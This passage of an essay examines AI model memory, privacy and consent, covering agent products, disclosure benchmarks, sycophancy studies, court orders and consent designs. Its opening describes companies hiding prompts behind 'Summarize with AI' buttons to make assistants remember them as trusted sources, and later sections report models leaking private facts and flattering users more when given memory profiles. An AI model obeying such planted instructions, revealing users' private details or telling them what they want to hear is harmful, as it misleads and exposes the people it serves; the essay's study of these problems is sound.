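Other companies have tried to reach users through memory without buying ads. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Microsoft's security researchers found more than fifty prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The companies used the prompts to tell assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or recommend its products first. Someone who clicked a button for a summary could have ended up with a company's instruction in their assistant's memory. The assistant company's promises about its own ads don't cover such instructions.

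All of this is documented, at least as company policy or attempted practice. A common prediction is that companies will also design assistants to keep people talking, and Roytburg (2025) reports an expert's view that this would be Meta's next step. Companies have an incentive to do so, since longer conversations supply more material for ads, and OpenAI's ad pilot passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. But an incentive isn't evidence that a company has acted on it, and OpenAI states that it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent.

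### Agents that use the user's accounts

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both launched in September 2026, are agents that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes "always-on" assistants that can work on their own. Dots can schedule meetings and arrange travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

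*Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse can read a user's email, fill in forms, negotiate for her and pay with her card, and that it keeps working after she closes the app. It can also connect to her calendar and health information. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compares Muse to a computer on Meta's servers. *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) adds that it can order groceries and call customer service.

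Suppose the user asks an agent like these to request two weeks' unpaid leave from her manager. The software gives the model her request and any stored notes that seem relevant, including one about an antidepressant, which is fairly close in meaning to a request for leave. Because a reason makes a request more persuasive, the model writes that she has been sleeping badly and has started new medication. The agent then sends the email from her account. In the wine example, the remark appeared on her own screen. Here her manager may read it before she does, and she can't remove it from his inbox by changing her memory settings.

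An agent that phones a shop to return a mattress could reveal the user's insomnia by giving it as the reason. An agent that emails friends a dinner invitation could explain that there will be no wine because of Daniel's drinking. Private facts are often useful in a negotiation. A landlord who hears that a tenant is on unpaid leave may agree to wait for the rent, or may decide not to renew her lease.

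Both companies have built controls for these agents. Muse runs each user's agent and data in an isolated virtual machine, according to Constantin. A separate system called Sentinel distinguishes permission to read from permission to change things, and asks the user before any consequential action. Meta also keeps a record of every action. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

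Such controls suit cases where an agent might do something its user didn't want done. The leave request is harder, because she did want the agent to email her manager and objects only to the one sentence that mentions her prescription. Her permission to send the email didn't cover that disclosure. She could read every message before the agent sends it, but that would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

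Meta uses chats with Meta AI to choose ads but says it keeps Muse conversations out of its advertising systems. Constantin points out that this separation is a matter of policy until Meta releases a planned confidential version, in which the company could not see into the user's workspace. A person who uses both assistants has to keep track of which one she is talking to if she wants to know whether mentioning hiking could affect the ads she sees.

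### Tests of disclosure in the wrong setting

*CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues at Meta, tests how often models disclose remembered facts to the wrong recipient. The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each. They gave a model all of a person's facts as memories and asked it to write messages such as a loan application or a note to a doctor. The design follows contextual integrity, so whether a fact belongs depends on the message. Mild hypertension, for instance, belongs in a request for a medical check-up but not in one for investment advice.

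GPT-5 played three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy and labelled which facts belonged in which contexts. The researchers counted only cases where all three agreed. They then measured how many necessary facts each model shared, and how many facts it revealed inappropriately at least once across all the tasks and five drafts of each message. The table gives the results for six of the eight models.

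| Model | Facts revealed at least once in a wrong setting | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The 25.1 percent for GPT-5 is the share of facts it should have withheld but had revealed after 40 tasks with five drafts each, not the share of its messages that leaked something. It had revealed 0.1 percent of those facts after one task, and 9.6 percent after 40 tasks with one draft each. For someone who sends one version of each message, the 9.6 percent is the relevant figure, and it is still about one in ten of the facts she would want kept out of some message.

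The same prompt exposed different facts each time, so Mireshghallah and colleagues describe the leaks as arbitrary, but some facts probably leak repeatedly while others stay safe. If every fact were equally likely to leak and the drafts were independent, five drafts would have raised the leak rate from 9.6 percent to about 40 percent (1 − 0.904⁵). The actual figure was much lower. Models tended to choose the right subject and then include too much detail about it. When told to be careful about privacy, they shared almost nothing, so the instruction didn't improve their judgement.

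The benchmark probably overstates the risk for an ordinary user in some ways. The invented lives are unusually eventful, and the software supplied every memory each time instead of selecting a few. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that such tests give the model a flat list and leave it to work out what is relevant. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 may have benefited from being tested against labels it had produced.

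Training can help where instructions didn't. In *It Takes Two* (2026), researchers trained a small open model to judge what belongs in each setting, and its rate of inappropriate disclosure on CIMemories after 48 tasks fell from about 26 percent to below 5 percent. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model trained further to be helpful may volunteer sensitive details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company could therefore make this problem worse while improving its assistant in other ways.

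*CI-Work* found a similar problem with workplace agents. Models violated privacy norms in 15.8 to 50.9 percent of cases, and those that did the work better often leaked more. *Loose Lips* (2026) extends CIMemories to conversations between two agents, each with its own user's profile. Many negotiations might soon take place this way, with no person reading the exchange.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) provide the most direct evidence about commercial products. In June and July 2026 they created accounts for two invented people on five assistants, told each assistant up to 83 personal facts, and later asked about those facts in new chats. They also tried to get the assistants to send email, which only Gemini did without further help. They counted a message as a leak if it contained a fact that nobody had mentioned in that chat.

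Gemini leaked the requested fact in 31.9 percent of attempts, and it leaked 59 of the 83 facts at least once. The leaked facts included a home address, a mother's maiden name, heavy drinking and surgery after a miscarriage. Gemini leaked identifiers such as ID numbers much less often, about 10 percent of the time. The experiment shows that such leaks are possible in a product people use, but not how common they are, because Jarin and colleagues used prompts designed to draw facts out and had planted many of the facts in pasted text containing phrases such as "remember this".

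The study's other results bear on how well a user can prevent such leaks. With only persistent memory left, ChatGPT revealed 71 percent of the facts in response to direct questions, although its visible memory listed only 40 percent. For Claude, both figures were 25 percent. The researchers then deleted all chats and memories and waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still gave the right fact in about 27 percent of its answers to direct questions, compared with 0.6 percent for Claude and none for Gemini. (These figures are for accounts without the planted phrases.) Deletion may have needed more time, since OpenAI warns of delays. But some of the surviving facts, such as ulcerative colitis, would be hard to guess, and a user who has deleted a fact can reasonably assume it will no longer reach her manager.

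### Answers that agree too readily

A memory can also change an answer without appearing in it. A study of 38 people, highlighted by the Columbia Journalism Review, found that memory made chatbots more likely to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). This is a less obvious case of purpose drift. A student describes her revision timetable to get help with revision, but the stored details may later affect whether the assistant tells her she behaved badly towards a friend.

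*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), by Jain, Park and colleagues, draws on two weeks of conversations between 38 US college students and a chatbot built for the study. The students made 90 queries each on average, and the researchers condensed each person's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

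| Model | Sycophantic answers without memory | Change with a memory profile (points) | Change with the full conversations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |

The full conversations contain everything in the profile and more, yet they had much less effect on three models than the profile did. This is probably because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information about the user. If so, a developer could keep the memory and reduce the flattery by rewording the instruction. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so memory doesn't explain the whole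 effect.

Political answers changed less. When a model had correctly inferred a participant's politics, its explanations of policy moved towards her views by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but they showed no clear change when it hadn't. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, nobody has directly tested whether memory affects which news or news sources an assistant presents.

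After withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly. The result for GPT 5.1 is consistent with the company having made progress, and it shows that a model can have a profile of the user without becoming more agreeable. However, the experiment used the researchers' own memory system, so it doesn't measure the effect of ChatGPT's memory.

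Users can hardly have agreed to this effect, because they can't see it. A person who asks whether she was wrong gets one answer and has nothing to compare it with. She could ask again in a temporary chat that doesn't draw on memory, but only if she suspected that her profile had influenced the reply. She also may not want to find out. The Columbia Journalism Review cites a study in *Science* in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use those models again.

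### Courts, investigators and leaks

The company doesn't plan every new use. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chat records it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in the copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers. The order covered most consumer accounts, including their deleted and temporary chats. If a user followed OpenAI's instructions that month to delete a conversation about her antidepressant, OpenAI still had to keep it.

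OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, and appealed. It said it stored the records separately, where only a small legal and security team could reach them. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld this in January 2026. The publishers had a legitimate need for the chats because they were trying to show how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The court restricted who could read the chats, but the remaining details could still identify some people.

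Investigators can ask for a particular person's records. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported what it believed was the first known US warrant seeking a ChatGPT user's data from OpenAI. Homeland Security agents were looking for the administrator of child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about two innocuous prompts he had used. The same legal power can be used in much less serious cases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that conversations with ChatGPT have no equivalent of the legal privilege that covers conversations with a lawyer, and has argued that they should.

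Chat records have also leaked. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, including chat histories, open to anyone on the internet. That summer, conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by link turned up in Google searches. Those users had ticked a box making the chats discoverable, but many apparently hadn't understood what they were consenting to, and OpenAI removed the option.

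These cases concerned chats, not memory profiles. A profile would also contain inferences, so a court might treat an entry like "User has depression" as evidence even though the user never said so.

Accepting an assistant's memory doesn't mean agreeing to court orders covering the remembered data, though a court doesn't need the user's consent. Companies can still tell users plainly that deletion has legal exceptions, which would matter most to people with a particular reason to worry, such as someone in a custody dispute.

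### New uses that could protect the user

Crisis detection is probably the best case for using remembered information in a way the user didn't request. Suppose someone tells an assistant on Monday that he no longer wants to live, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask which local bridges are highest. An assistant that remembers Monday's chat can respond to the danger instead of treating the question as a tourist's. OpenAI's allowance for using limited context in rare, high-risk situations fits this case, even if he has turned personalisation off.

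Medicine accepts a similar exception when doctors treat an unconscious patient without consent, on the assumption that she would want to live. The comparison is imperfect because a person typing to an assistant is conscious and may have refused memory on purpose. The EU's GDPR lets a company process health data to protect someone's vital interests, but only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent.

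The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on who receives the information. The user gets only an awkward reply if the assistant just answers more carefully and suggests a helpline. But if the company alerts the police, officers could come to her door, and fear of that might stop other people from confiding at all. OpenAI made roughly this distinction in August 2025, when it said that it might refer threats against others to the police but was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

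Many people would probably agree in advance to have remembered information used to give them a more careful answer, and fewer to have it used to call the police. Users who accept memory for restaurant tips and camera equipment haven't necessarily agreed to either use, but a company could ask them about both while they are well.

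## Asking for consent: defaults, prompts and renewal

A company can ask for consent to memory when the user first gets the feature, when the assistant is about to save something, or again after the profile has changed. The timing and wording of the request affect the answer so strongly that a recorded "yes" can mean very little.

### Opt-in and opt-out

An opt-in default meets the condition that consent be an affirmative act, because memory stays off until the user turns it on. Under an opt-out default, the company can't tell whether a user who leaves memory on wants it or never noticed the setting.

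Some of the best field evidence on defaults comes from cookie notices. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. One kind listed purposes such as analytics and marketing, each with its own box, which was already ticked for some visitors and empty for others. They compared their results with logs from Cookiebot, a company that supplies similar notices to other websites.

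| Share accepting all cookies | Boxes empty | Boxes already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping website | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Websites using Cookiebot | 5.59% | 98.84% |

These percentages leave out visitors who ignored the notice. On the German website, 0.16 percent was two people out of 1,239.

In the same study, more visitors accepted cookies than declined them when the notice had equally plain "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, so the low acceptance with empty boxes doesn't show that almost nobody wants cookies. Accepting everything took one click with the buttons, while visitors with empty boxes had to tick each one. Someone who is mildly willing to share data won't do that much work for a shop. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people accepted all cookies more than half the time when the banner had no manipulative design. Putting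 an option behind extra clicks pushed them towards whatever was easier to reach.

The high rates are no more reliable. Utz and colleagues asked 61 people why they had clicked on a notice, and 44 said it annoyed them. Sixteen thought the site wouldn't work otherwise, 13 clicked out of habit and 11 wanted to protect their privacy (people could give several reasons). Of 94 who explained what they thought "Decline" would do, 28 expected to lose access to the site, and 12 expected it to do the same thing as "Accept". Few visitors answered the survey, so these proportions are rough. But a person who accepts because she thinks she will otherwise lose access hasn't made the choice that the log records.

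Memory differs from cookies because the user gets a benefit in return. More people would probably turn on a feature that remembers which camera they own than would tick a box for marketing. But under an opt-in default, some people who would like the feature would never find the setting, and so would miss out on it.

Farronato and colleagues estimated this kind of burden for cookies. In their model, people who must decide separately on every website do best when the banner displays all the options clearly and treats no answer as acceptance. European law doesn't count silence as consent, so that default would not produce valid consent there. Many people in the researchers' survey were also confused about what the default was. The model's result applies better to remembering a user's taste for short replies than to remembering her prescription, where a wrong guess does more harm.

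### Permission to track on the iPhone

Apple's App Tracking Transparency, introduced in April 2021, requires an iPhone app to ask before it tracks the user across other companies' apps and websites. Users can also stop apps from asking. In *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) describe the framework as effectively moving tracking for targeted advertising from opt-out to opt-in.

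The share of people who agree to tracking has risen. IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* relays figures from the analytics company Adjust, which measured 16 percent in May 2021 and 25 percent in its 2022 report. Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) says the share has kept rising and suggests that better prompts, messages and introductory screens probably contributed. If so, the share has risen partly because companies have become better at asking.

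AppsFlyer, another analytics company, put the global rate at 49 percent in the first quarter of 2025, according to Martechvibe's *The ATT Effect*. Such figures depend on which apps a company measures and whom it counts. Suppose 30 of 100 people have blocked all requests, and 35 of the other 70 agree when asked. The rate is then 50 percent among people who saw a prompt but 35 percent among everyone.

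The wording of a prompt also affects how many people consent. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 American and British adults either the prompt that Apple requires for other companies' apps, which asks about being "tracked", or the one it uses for its own personalised ads. The tracking prompt lowered the opt-in rate by 12.4 percentage points. An assistant company would likewise write the request for its own memory feature. "Pick up where you left off?" and "Let us keep a profile of you?" could both accurately describe the same setting, but I expect far more people would agree to the first.

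A consent rate would be more informative if it stayed about the same whether memory is on or off by default, and across different neutral wordings. It would also help to know whether people keep memory on after seeing what it has stored.

### Asking when the assistant saves something

A prompt when a memory is saved is better suited to the requirements that consent be informed and specific, because the user can read the actual note. When Zhang and colleagues interviewed people about ChatGPT's memory, one wanted to "decide whether to add after generation", and another imagined a warning icon that would show an update and ask whether to accept it. The researchers propose that each new memory stay "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it.

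Monteiro and colleagues recommend a similar check for inferences, with the relevant chat shown beside each one. In their data, such a check might catch 37 of the 215 inferences that people reviewed, or 17 percent. Of these, 22 were inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 were accurate but exposed something the person didn't want the system to have. The software had put more sensitive inferences first, so the share among everyday memories would probably be lower, and most prompts would interrupt people over notes they didn't mind.

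Claude asks for consent only on sensitive topics, through a notice that appears once, when it first leaves such a topic out of memory. If the woman in the wine example ignores the notice, Claude stores nothing about her antidepressant. According to Anthropic, if she accepts, Claude saves such details from then on but doesn't add earlier ones. A notice then appears above the message box each time Claude saves a sensitive detail, so she can review the memory or change the setting.

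If she ignores a later notice, however, Claude keeps the detail it has already saved. The first notice therefore asks for her consent, while later ones give her a chance to object. This is fair if she understood what she accepted the first time.

The offer could be more specific. A single setting covers every sensitive topic, so a user who wants Claude to remember an allergy must also let it save her political views. The offer also comes while she is thinking about her sleep, when present bias would be strongest. Because it comes only once, a hasty answer lasts until she changes it in the settings.

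*Ghost of the past* (2024) describes an early experiment with a more detailed notice. Of 40 people interviewed beforehand, 35 had never opened ChatGPT's memory panel. In a five-day study, 36 other people then used a chatbot with a panel that listed private facts a model could infer from their messages and memories. They could click on a fact to see the words it came from, and edit or delete those words. People spent about 30 seconds on privacy in each daily task with this panel, compared with 24 seconds with an ordinary memory page. Afterwards, GPT-4o could infer significantly less private information from what remained.

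Six extra seconds is a short delay. However, the participants came from a university campus, averaged 24 years old and took part over online calls. Five days is also too short to show how people would respond to their hundredth notice.

An assistant could also ask before it uses a memory. *Before Bringing It Up* distinguishes between permission to keep information, permission to use it in a particular situation and permission to mention it openly. One interviewee wanted the AI companion to ask before every use, though constant questions would interrupt a conversation. At the dinner-planning session, asking "Should I take your antidepressant into account?" would reveal the prescription to the colleague, just as the answer did. The assistant would have to ask whether it may use a health detail without saying which one, and even that question would reveal that it has one.

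### Ten memories a week

Suppose an assistant saves ten memories a week about one user, which is a lot by past standards. In the audit by Dash and colleagues, users with memories had about 32 each after at least 90 days of active use, or at most about two and a half a week. An assistant that remembers more could easily reach ten.

The table gives estimates of how often different designs would interrupt her in the first year. The median visitor to the German website took four to five seconds over a simple cookie notice and seven to eight over one with several boxes, so the estimates use five seconds for a quick click. They assume fifteen seconds for reading a note and thinking about it. The last row is based on Dash and colleagues' finding that 7 percent of memories contained special-category data.

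| Design | Interruptions | Decisions | Time at 5 seconds each | Time at 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every memory | 520 | 520 | 43 minutes | 130 minutes |
| Weekly digest of ten memories | 52 | 520 | 43 minutes | 130 minutes |
| Prompt the first time each of 15 categories comes up | Up to 15 | Up to 15 | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Prompt for each sensitive memory | 36 | 36 | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

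Even the most demanding design takes less than an hour a year if she clicks quickly, so the main difficulty is her attention rather than her time. If the assistant asks about everything, she sees about thirteen prompts on matters such as her taste in music for each one on something sensitive. She learns that "Save" is nearly always harmless, and she may have stopped reading the prompts by the time the assistant asks about the antidepressant.

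Research on security warnings supports this worry. In a 2015 experiment, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second viewing and kept falling. The drop was much smaller when the warning's appearance changed. A person who barely looks at a prompt can't learn much from it, though a brain scan doesn't show whether they have consented.

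With a weekly digest, the user makes the same number of decisions with a tenth of the interruptions. The digest also moves those decisions away from the moment when she wants help. If she sees the notes about bad sleep, new medication and unpaid leave together, she might notice what they suggest as a group, which separate prompts would hide.

The digest's weakness is the delay. If the assistant saves notes straight away, it could use the one about the antidepressant on Wednesday, before she reviews it on Sunday. If it holds the notes back, she has to repeat herself all week. She may also never open the digest, and then the company must decide how to treat her silence. Deleting unapproved notes would follow the rule that silence isn't consent, but it would frustrate people who like memory and don't want to review notes.

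### Rules by category

Xu and colleagues built FENCE, a system that asks users what to keep out of memory before they say anything sensitive. Users choose from 15 categories, including health, money, family and emotionally vulnerable experiences. A language model then checks their messages. If a conversation touches a protected category, nothing from it enters memory, though the assistant can still use the information in its current answers. By default, the conversation also disappears after 24 hours. A banner names the category and lets the user make an exception.

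Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory page with the same invented problem. With the ordinary page, only three found the memory controls, even though the researchers had told everyone to assume they didn't want the information kept. Seven asked the chatbot to forget it instead. Twelve found FENCE's behaviour easier to understand, and people rated it more usable and trustworthy. FENCE didn't significantly reduce mental effort, perhaps because people still had to choose categories and consider exceptions.

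FENCE starts with every category protected, and four people left all 15 categories that way. The cookie experiments are a reason not to read too much into those four. The other eleven people changed at least one category, so most engaged with the list, at least in an hour-long session with a researcher present. One kept professional details available to avoid having to explain them again.

Category rules can be too broad. A person who marks health as a protected category may still want the assistant to remember an allergy. One participant pointed out that FENCE would treat a fictional character's traumatic past as sensitive, although a novelist needs the assistant to remember it. The same person objected that one sensitive remark could exclude months of useful conversation in the same chat.

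The rules also depend on a model that can recognise the categories. On a test set of 1,300 messages, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94 percent of the labels human reviewers had assigned, and 66 percent of the labels it assigned were correct. The smaller model that FENCE used found 82 percent. Most of the test messages were sensitive by design, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the assigned labels in ordinary use. The user can add back a memory lost to a false alarm, but a missed label could let the assistant save the mention of the antidepressant.

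Setting rules in advance is like making one privacy choice in a web browser instead of answering a banner on every site. Farronato and colleagues estimate that browser-level controls for cookies would improve people's welfare by 150 percent more than banning manipulative banners. The gain comes from saving people time on repeated decisions. But memories vary more than cookies, so a rule about "health" will need more exceptions than one about marketing cookies.

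### Reflexive clicking

The main objection to asking for consent more often is that people start clicking without deciding. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that seeking consent for every decision by an AI agent would probably fail, because people learned from cookie banners to dismiss requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) supports this with interviews and a survey of software practitioners whose agents ask for permission. They described growing less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when short of time. Repeated approval may therefore come from habit or fatigue instead of growing trust, so many recorded approvals from one user might be weaker evidence of consent than a few.

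This is a strong objection to a prompt for every memory, but it doesn't show that all prompts fail. People can take a warning seriously if it usually signals a real danger. In "Alice in Warningland" (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million warnings shown by the Chrome and Firefox browsers. People clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing, but 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about security certificates, which often appeared on harmless sites.

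A company could therefore save harmless preferences under a general opt-in and ask separately only about sensitive ones. The estimated 36 prompts a year would be about one every ten days. Asking only about memories that pose a high or extreme privacy risk would produce fewer. Zaman and Hoque gave that rating to 3.63 percent of ChatGPT's memory logs, which would mean about 19 prompts for 520 memories. The number would vary a lot between people, since sensitive memories seem to be concentrated in some profiles. Someone managing a long illness could see a prompt every day, and one clear decision about the illness would work better for them than answering the same question repeatedly.

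A company can also reduce prompts by having a model predict what the user would say. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which trains models to predict how people want their memories used, warns against treating a predicted preference as consent. A company could reasonably use the prediction to decide when to ask, but it still needs the user's own answer, just as a doctor who correctly guesses that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her.

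Prompts tied to risk, like any review of single notes, can miss what notes reveal in combination. The user's bad sleep and her request for unpaid leave might each seem ordinary, and the inference that she is going through a difficult time might appear only when background synthesis combines them. The assistant would then need to ask her about the resulting sentence. Prompting the user also cannot obtain Daniel's consent to a note about his drinking.

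### Asking again when the profile or its use changes

Under renewal, consent covers only the profile and uses a person knew about, so the company asks again when either changes substantially. This keeps consent specific and gives people a regular chance to withdraw. A permission can become outdated without anyone acting in bad faith. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

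Medical researchers have tried renewing consent, an approach they call dynamic consent. Biobanks, which store blood and tissue for future research, often ask donors for one broad permission. Jane Kaye and colleagues proposed in 2015 that donors instead use an online account, where they could learn about new studies, agree to some and not others, and change their minds. They could also choose how often researchers contact them.

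The CHRIS study of health in South Tyrol, in northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since 2011 and recruited more than 13,000 people. This shows that a large study can use dynamic consent for years, but finding out whether participants understand more or choose better than they would under broad consent would require comparing similar groups.

Kristin Solum Steinsbekk and colleagues argued in 2013 that broad consent, combined with competent ethics review and active information for donors, is more sustainable than dynamic consent. Their argument is stronger for biobanks than for assistants. An ethics committee examines a new study before researchers use a donor's blood, but no comparable independent body has to approve a new use of what an assistant remembers about a person. However, it is harder to say when an assistant company should ask for consent again, because a person's profile changes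 every day, while a biobank asks about separate studies.

The clearest time to ask for consent again is when data will go to a new recipient or serve a new purpose. Monteiro and colleagues asked people how comfortable they were, on a scale from 1 to 5, with different uses of inferences from their chats. The average was 3.75 for the AI company improving future conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the person's behalf. One participant felt they had already accepted the loss of privacy that came with the original service. Another insisted that OpenAI must always ask before sharing an inference with a third party. The study had only 18 participants, so the exact averages matter less than the gap between them, which suggests that agreeing to memory shouldn't count as agreeing to advertising.

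Growth of the profile is harder to handle. The pilot for *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* found that a system inferred more new personal attributes when memory was on, so a profile may quickly outgrow the one a user had in mind when she agreed. It would make more sense to ask again when the profile includes a new sensitive category, or when synthesis produces a new kind of conclusion, than after every hundred memories. Counting memories would be simple, and at ten a week it would mean about five requests a year, but one diagnosis matters more than a hundred notes about recipes.

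In the 20-fact model, a user could sensibly answer yes to "Is memory worth it?" even after each new fact had begun to leave her worse off. She would do better if the company showed her the profile and asked whether the assistant should keep adding to it. Deleting the least useful facts would also help her.

A renewal request should also state what has changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that companies keep numbered versions of their memory rules, so that users and auditors can see when the rules changed. Someone who chose ChatGPT's saved memories in 2024 could then have compared that feature with dreaming before agreeing to the switch.

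Finally, a user who refuses the new arrangement should be able to keep the old one. If she must accept advertising based on her saved memories or lose them all, she may agree just to avoid losing a year's worth of useful context. Likewise, if she never replies, the company can continue the uses she already accepted and hold off on the new one. Google partly followed this approach when it introduced Personal Intelligence, by letting existing Gmail connections keep working for simple lookups.

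## Limits on memory that do not depend on asking

Even a well-designed request for consent works only if the user reads it. Other protections limit what an assistant stores, how long it keeps a fact or where it can use it, so they also cover people who never open a settings page. Some also cover people who aren't users. For example, a rule against storing other people's health details would protect Daniel.

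### Categories never stored

The simplest limit is a list of subjects that the assistant doesn't save. A model checks each proposed note against the list and discards any that match. Among the main assistants, Claude has the firmest list, because users can't lift its ban on items such as government ID numbers. According to Anthropic, Claude tells the user when it refuses to save something for this reason.

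Such rules work only as well as the model that applies them, and OpenAI's 2024 commitment on health details shows how much can get through. Even a perfect filter leaves clues behind. An assistant that had never stored the word "antidepressant" might still hold notes about bad sleep and a standing Tuesday appointment. *InferPriv* (2026) tests this problem with ten invented people who have 27 everyday memories each. It adds notes that point to one sensitive trait, asks an assistant to write a routine message, and checks whether the message indirectly reveals the trait.

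When a fact is kept out of memory, the user also loses any benefit it would have brought, such as the fifth vaccination that ChatGPT suggested to a traveller. Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, propose a compromise called SP-Mem. It detects private details such as an address or a salary and puts a vaguer version in the memory that the assistant searches, for example by masking most of a number or replacing an exact figure with a range. It keeps the exact value in a separate protected store. To suggest a restaurant, the assistant can use the user's tastes without her home address, so the address stays in the protected store. If she does need the address for a form, the system asks her permission and then retrieves only that.

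SP-Mem still prompts the user, but only when a task needs the exact detail, which should happen much less often than saving one. In tests with invented users, Wang and colleagues found that SP-Mem personalised answers better than existing memory systems while exposing less private information. It works better for identifiers than for health information, because a masked card number is useless to a thief, but a colleague can still learn something from "takes a regular medicine".

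### Expiry dates

Computers often delete temporary files after a set time. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) proposes doing the same with every item in an assistant's memory. Similarly, the GDPR forbids companies to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than their purpose requires.

If the user's doctor wanted to try the antidepressant for eight weeks, the note about it could expire then unless the user mentioned the drug again. The assistant could then not reveal it a year later. But the wine question came after six weeks, so the expiry date would not have prevented the scene with the colleague.

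Research systems more often let memories fade by ranking older notes lower, so they come up less. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a faded note is still stored and the right question can retrieve it. Fading may spare a user some awkward reminders, but it doesn't satisfy a request to delete.

Setting the right retention period is difficult. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes a system that gives each category of fact its own rate of decay, and acknowledges that these rates rest on assumptions about how people's lives change. A prescription may last eight weeks or thirty years. An allergy usually matters for much longer than a travel plan, although a user may mention the allergy only once.

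Anthropic lets entries in Claude's memory expire only in some organisations that have set their own retention period for chats. Claude then deletes any entry that nobody has updated within that period, even while memory is paused. Each update restarts the period, so an allergy mentioned once would be deleted early, while a subject the user brings up every week could stay indefinitely. This is a reasonable way to clear out stale information, but it ignores how sensitive or important the information is.

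### Separate memories and limits on purpose

A purpose limit allows the assistant to use a fact only for tasks like the one the user shared it for. European law has a general version of this rule in the GDPR, which requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and not to process it in ways incompatible with them. The main difficulty is getting software to recognise the purpose.

Separating memory by project avoids some of that difficulty because the user has already sorted her conversations. In a Claude project about her health, Claude can use that project's memory and her general memory, but not the memory of a project about dinner parties. To keep the health project's memory out of her ordinary chats, she has to go back to a settings page and turn off "Use account memory" for the project.

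Software could also sort the memories. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when models should leave memories unused, notes that many assistants put every memory into the context. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* used that test on seven models to compare a plain list with two alternatives. One kept all the memories but grouped them under headings such as health and employment. The other withheld any memory that wasn't close enough in meaning to the question.

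| What the model received | Memories affected an unrelated answer | Failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| All memories in a plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| All memories under headings | About 47% | 20.7% |
| Only memories close to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Headings did not make the assistant less useful here, but they left most of the problem in place. They barely reduced answers that agree too readily, which stayed at around 95 percent. Withholding memories more than halved the leakage but made the assistant ignore helpful facts about three times as often. Neither result is close to what a user would want. The test used small profiles, and sorting hundreds of memories would probably be harder.

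A strict purpose limit has to keep irrelevant memories out of the model's context, because telling the model not to mention them may not be enough. *Privacy Collapse* found that further training can undo that restraint. Even a reply that doesn't mention a memory can reveal that the model was given it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave a model 15 memories from one person's profile and tried to infer from its reply whether a particular memory was among them. They did better than chance even in a case where the reply never mentioned the memory. A colleague glancing at a screen couldn't do this, but a company that receives thousands of an assistant's messages might.

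### Deletion that follows a fact

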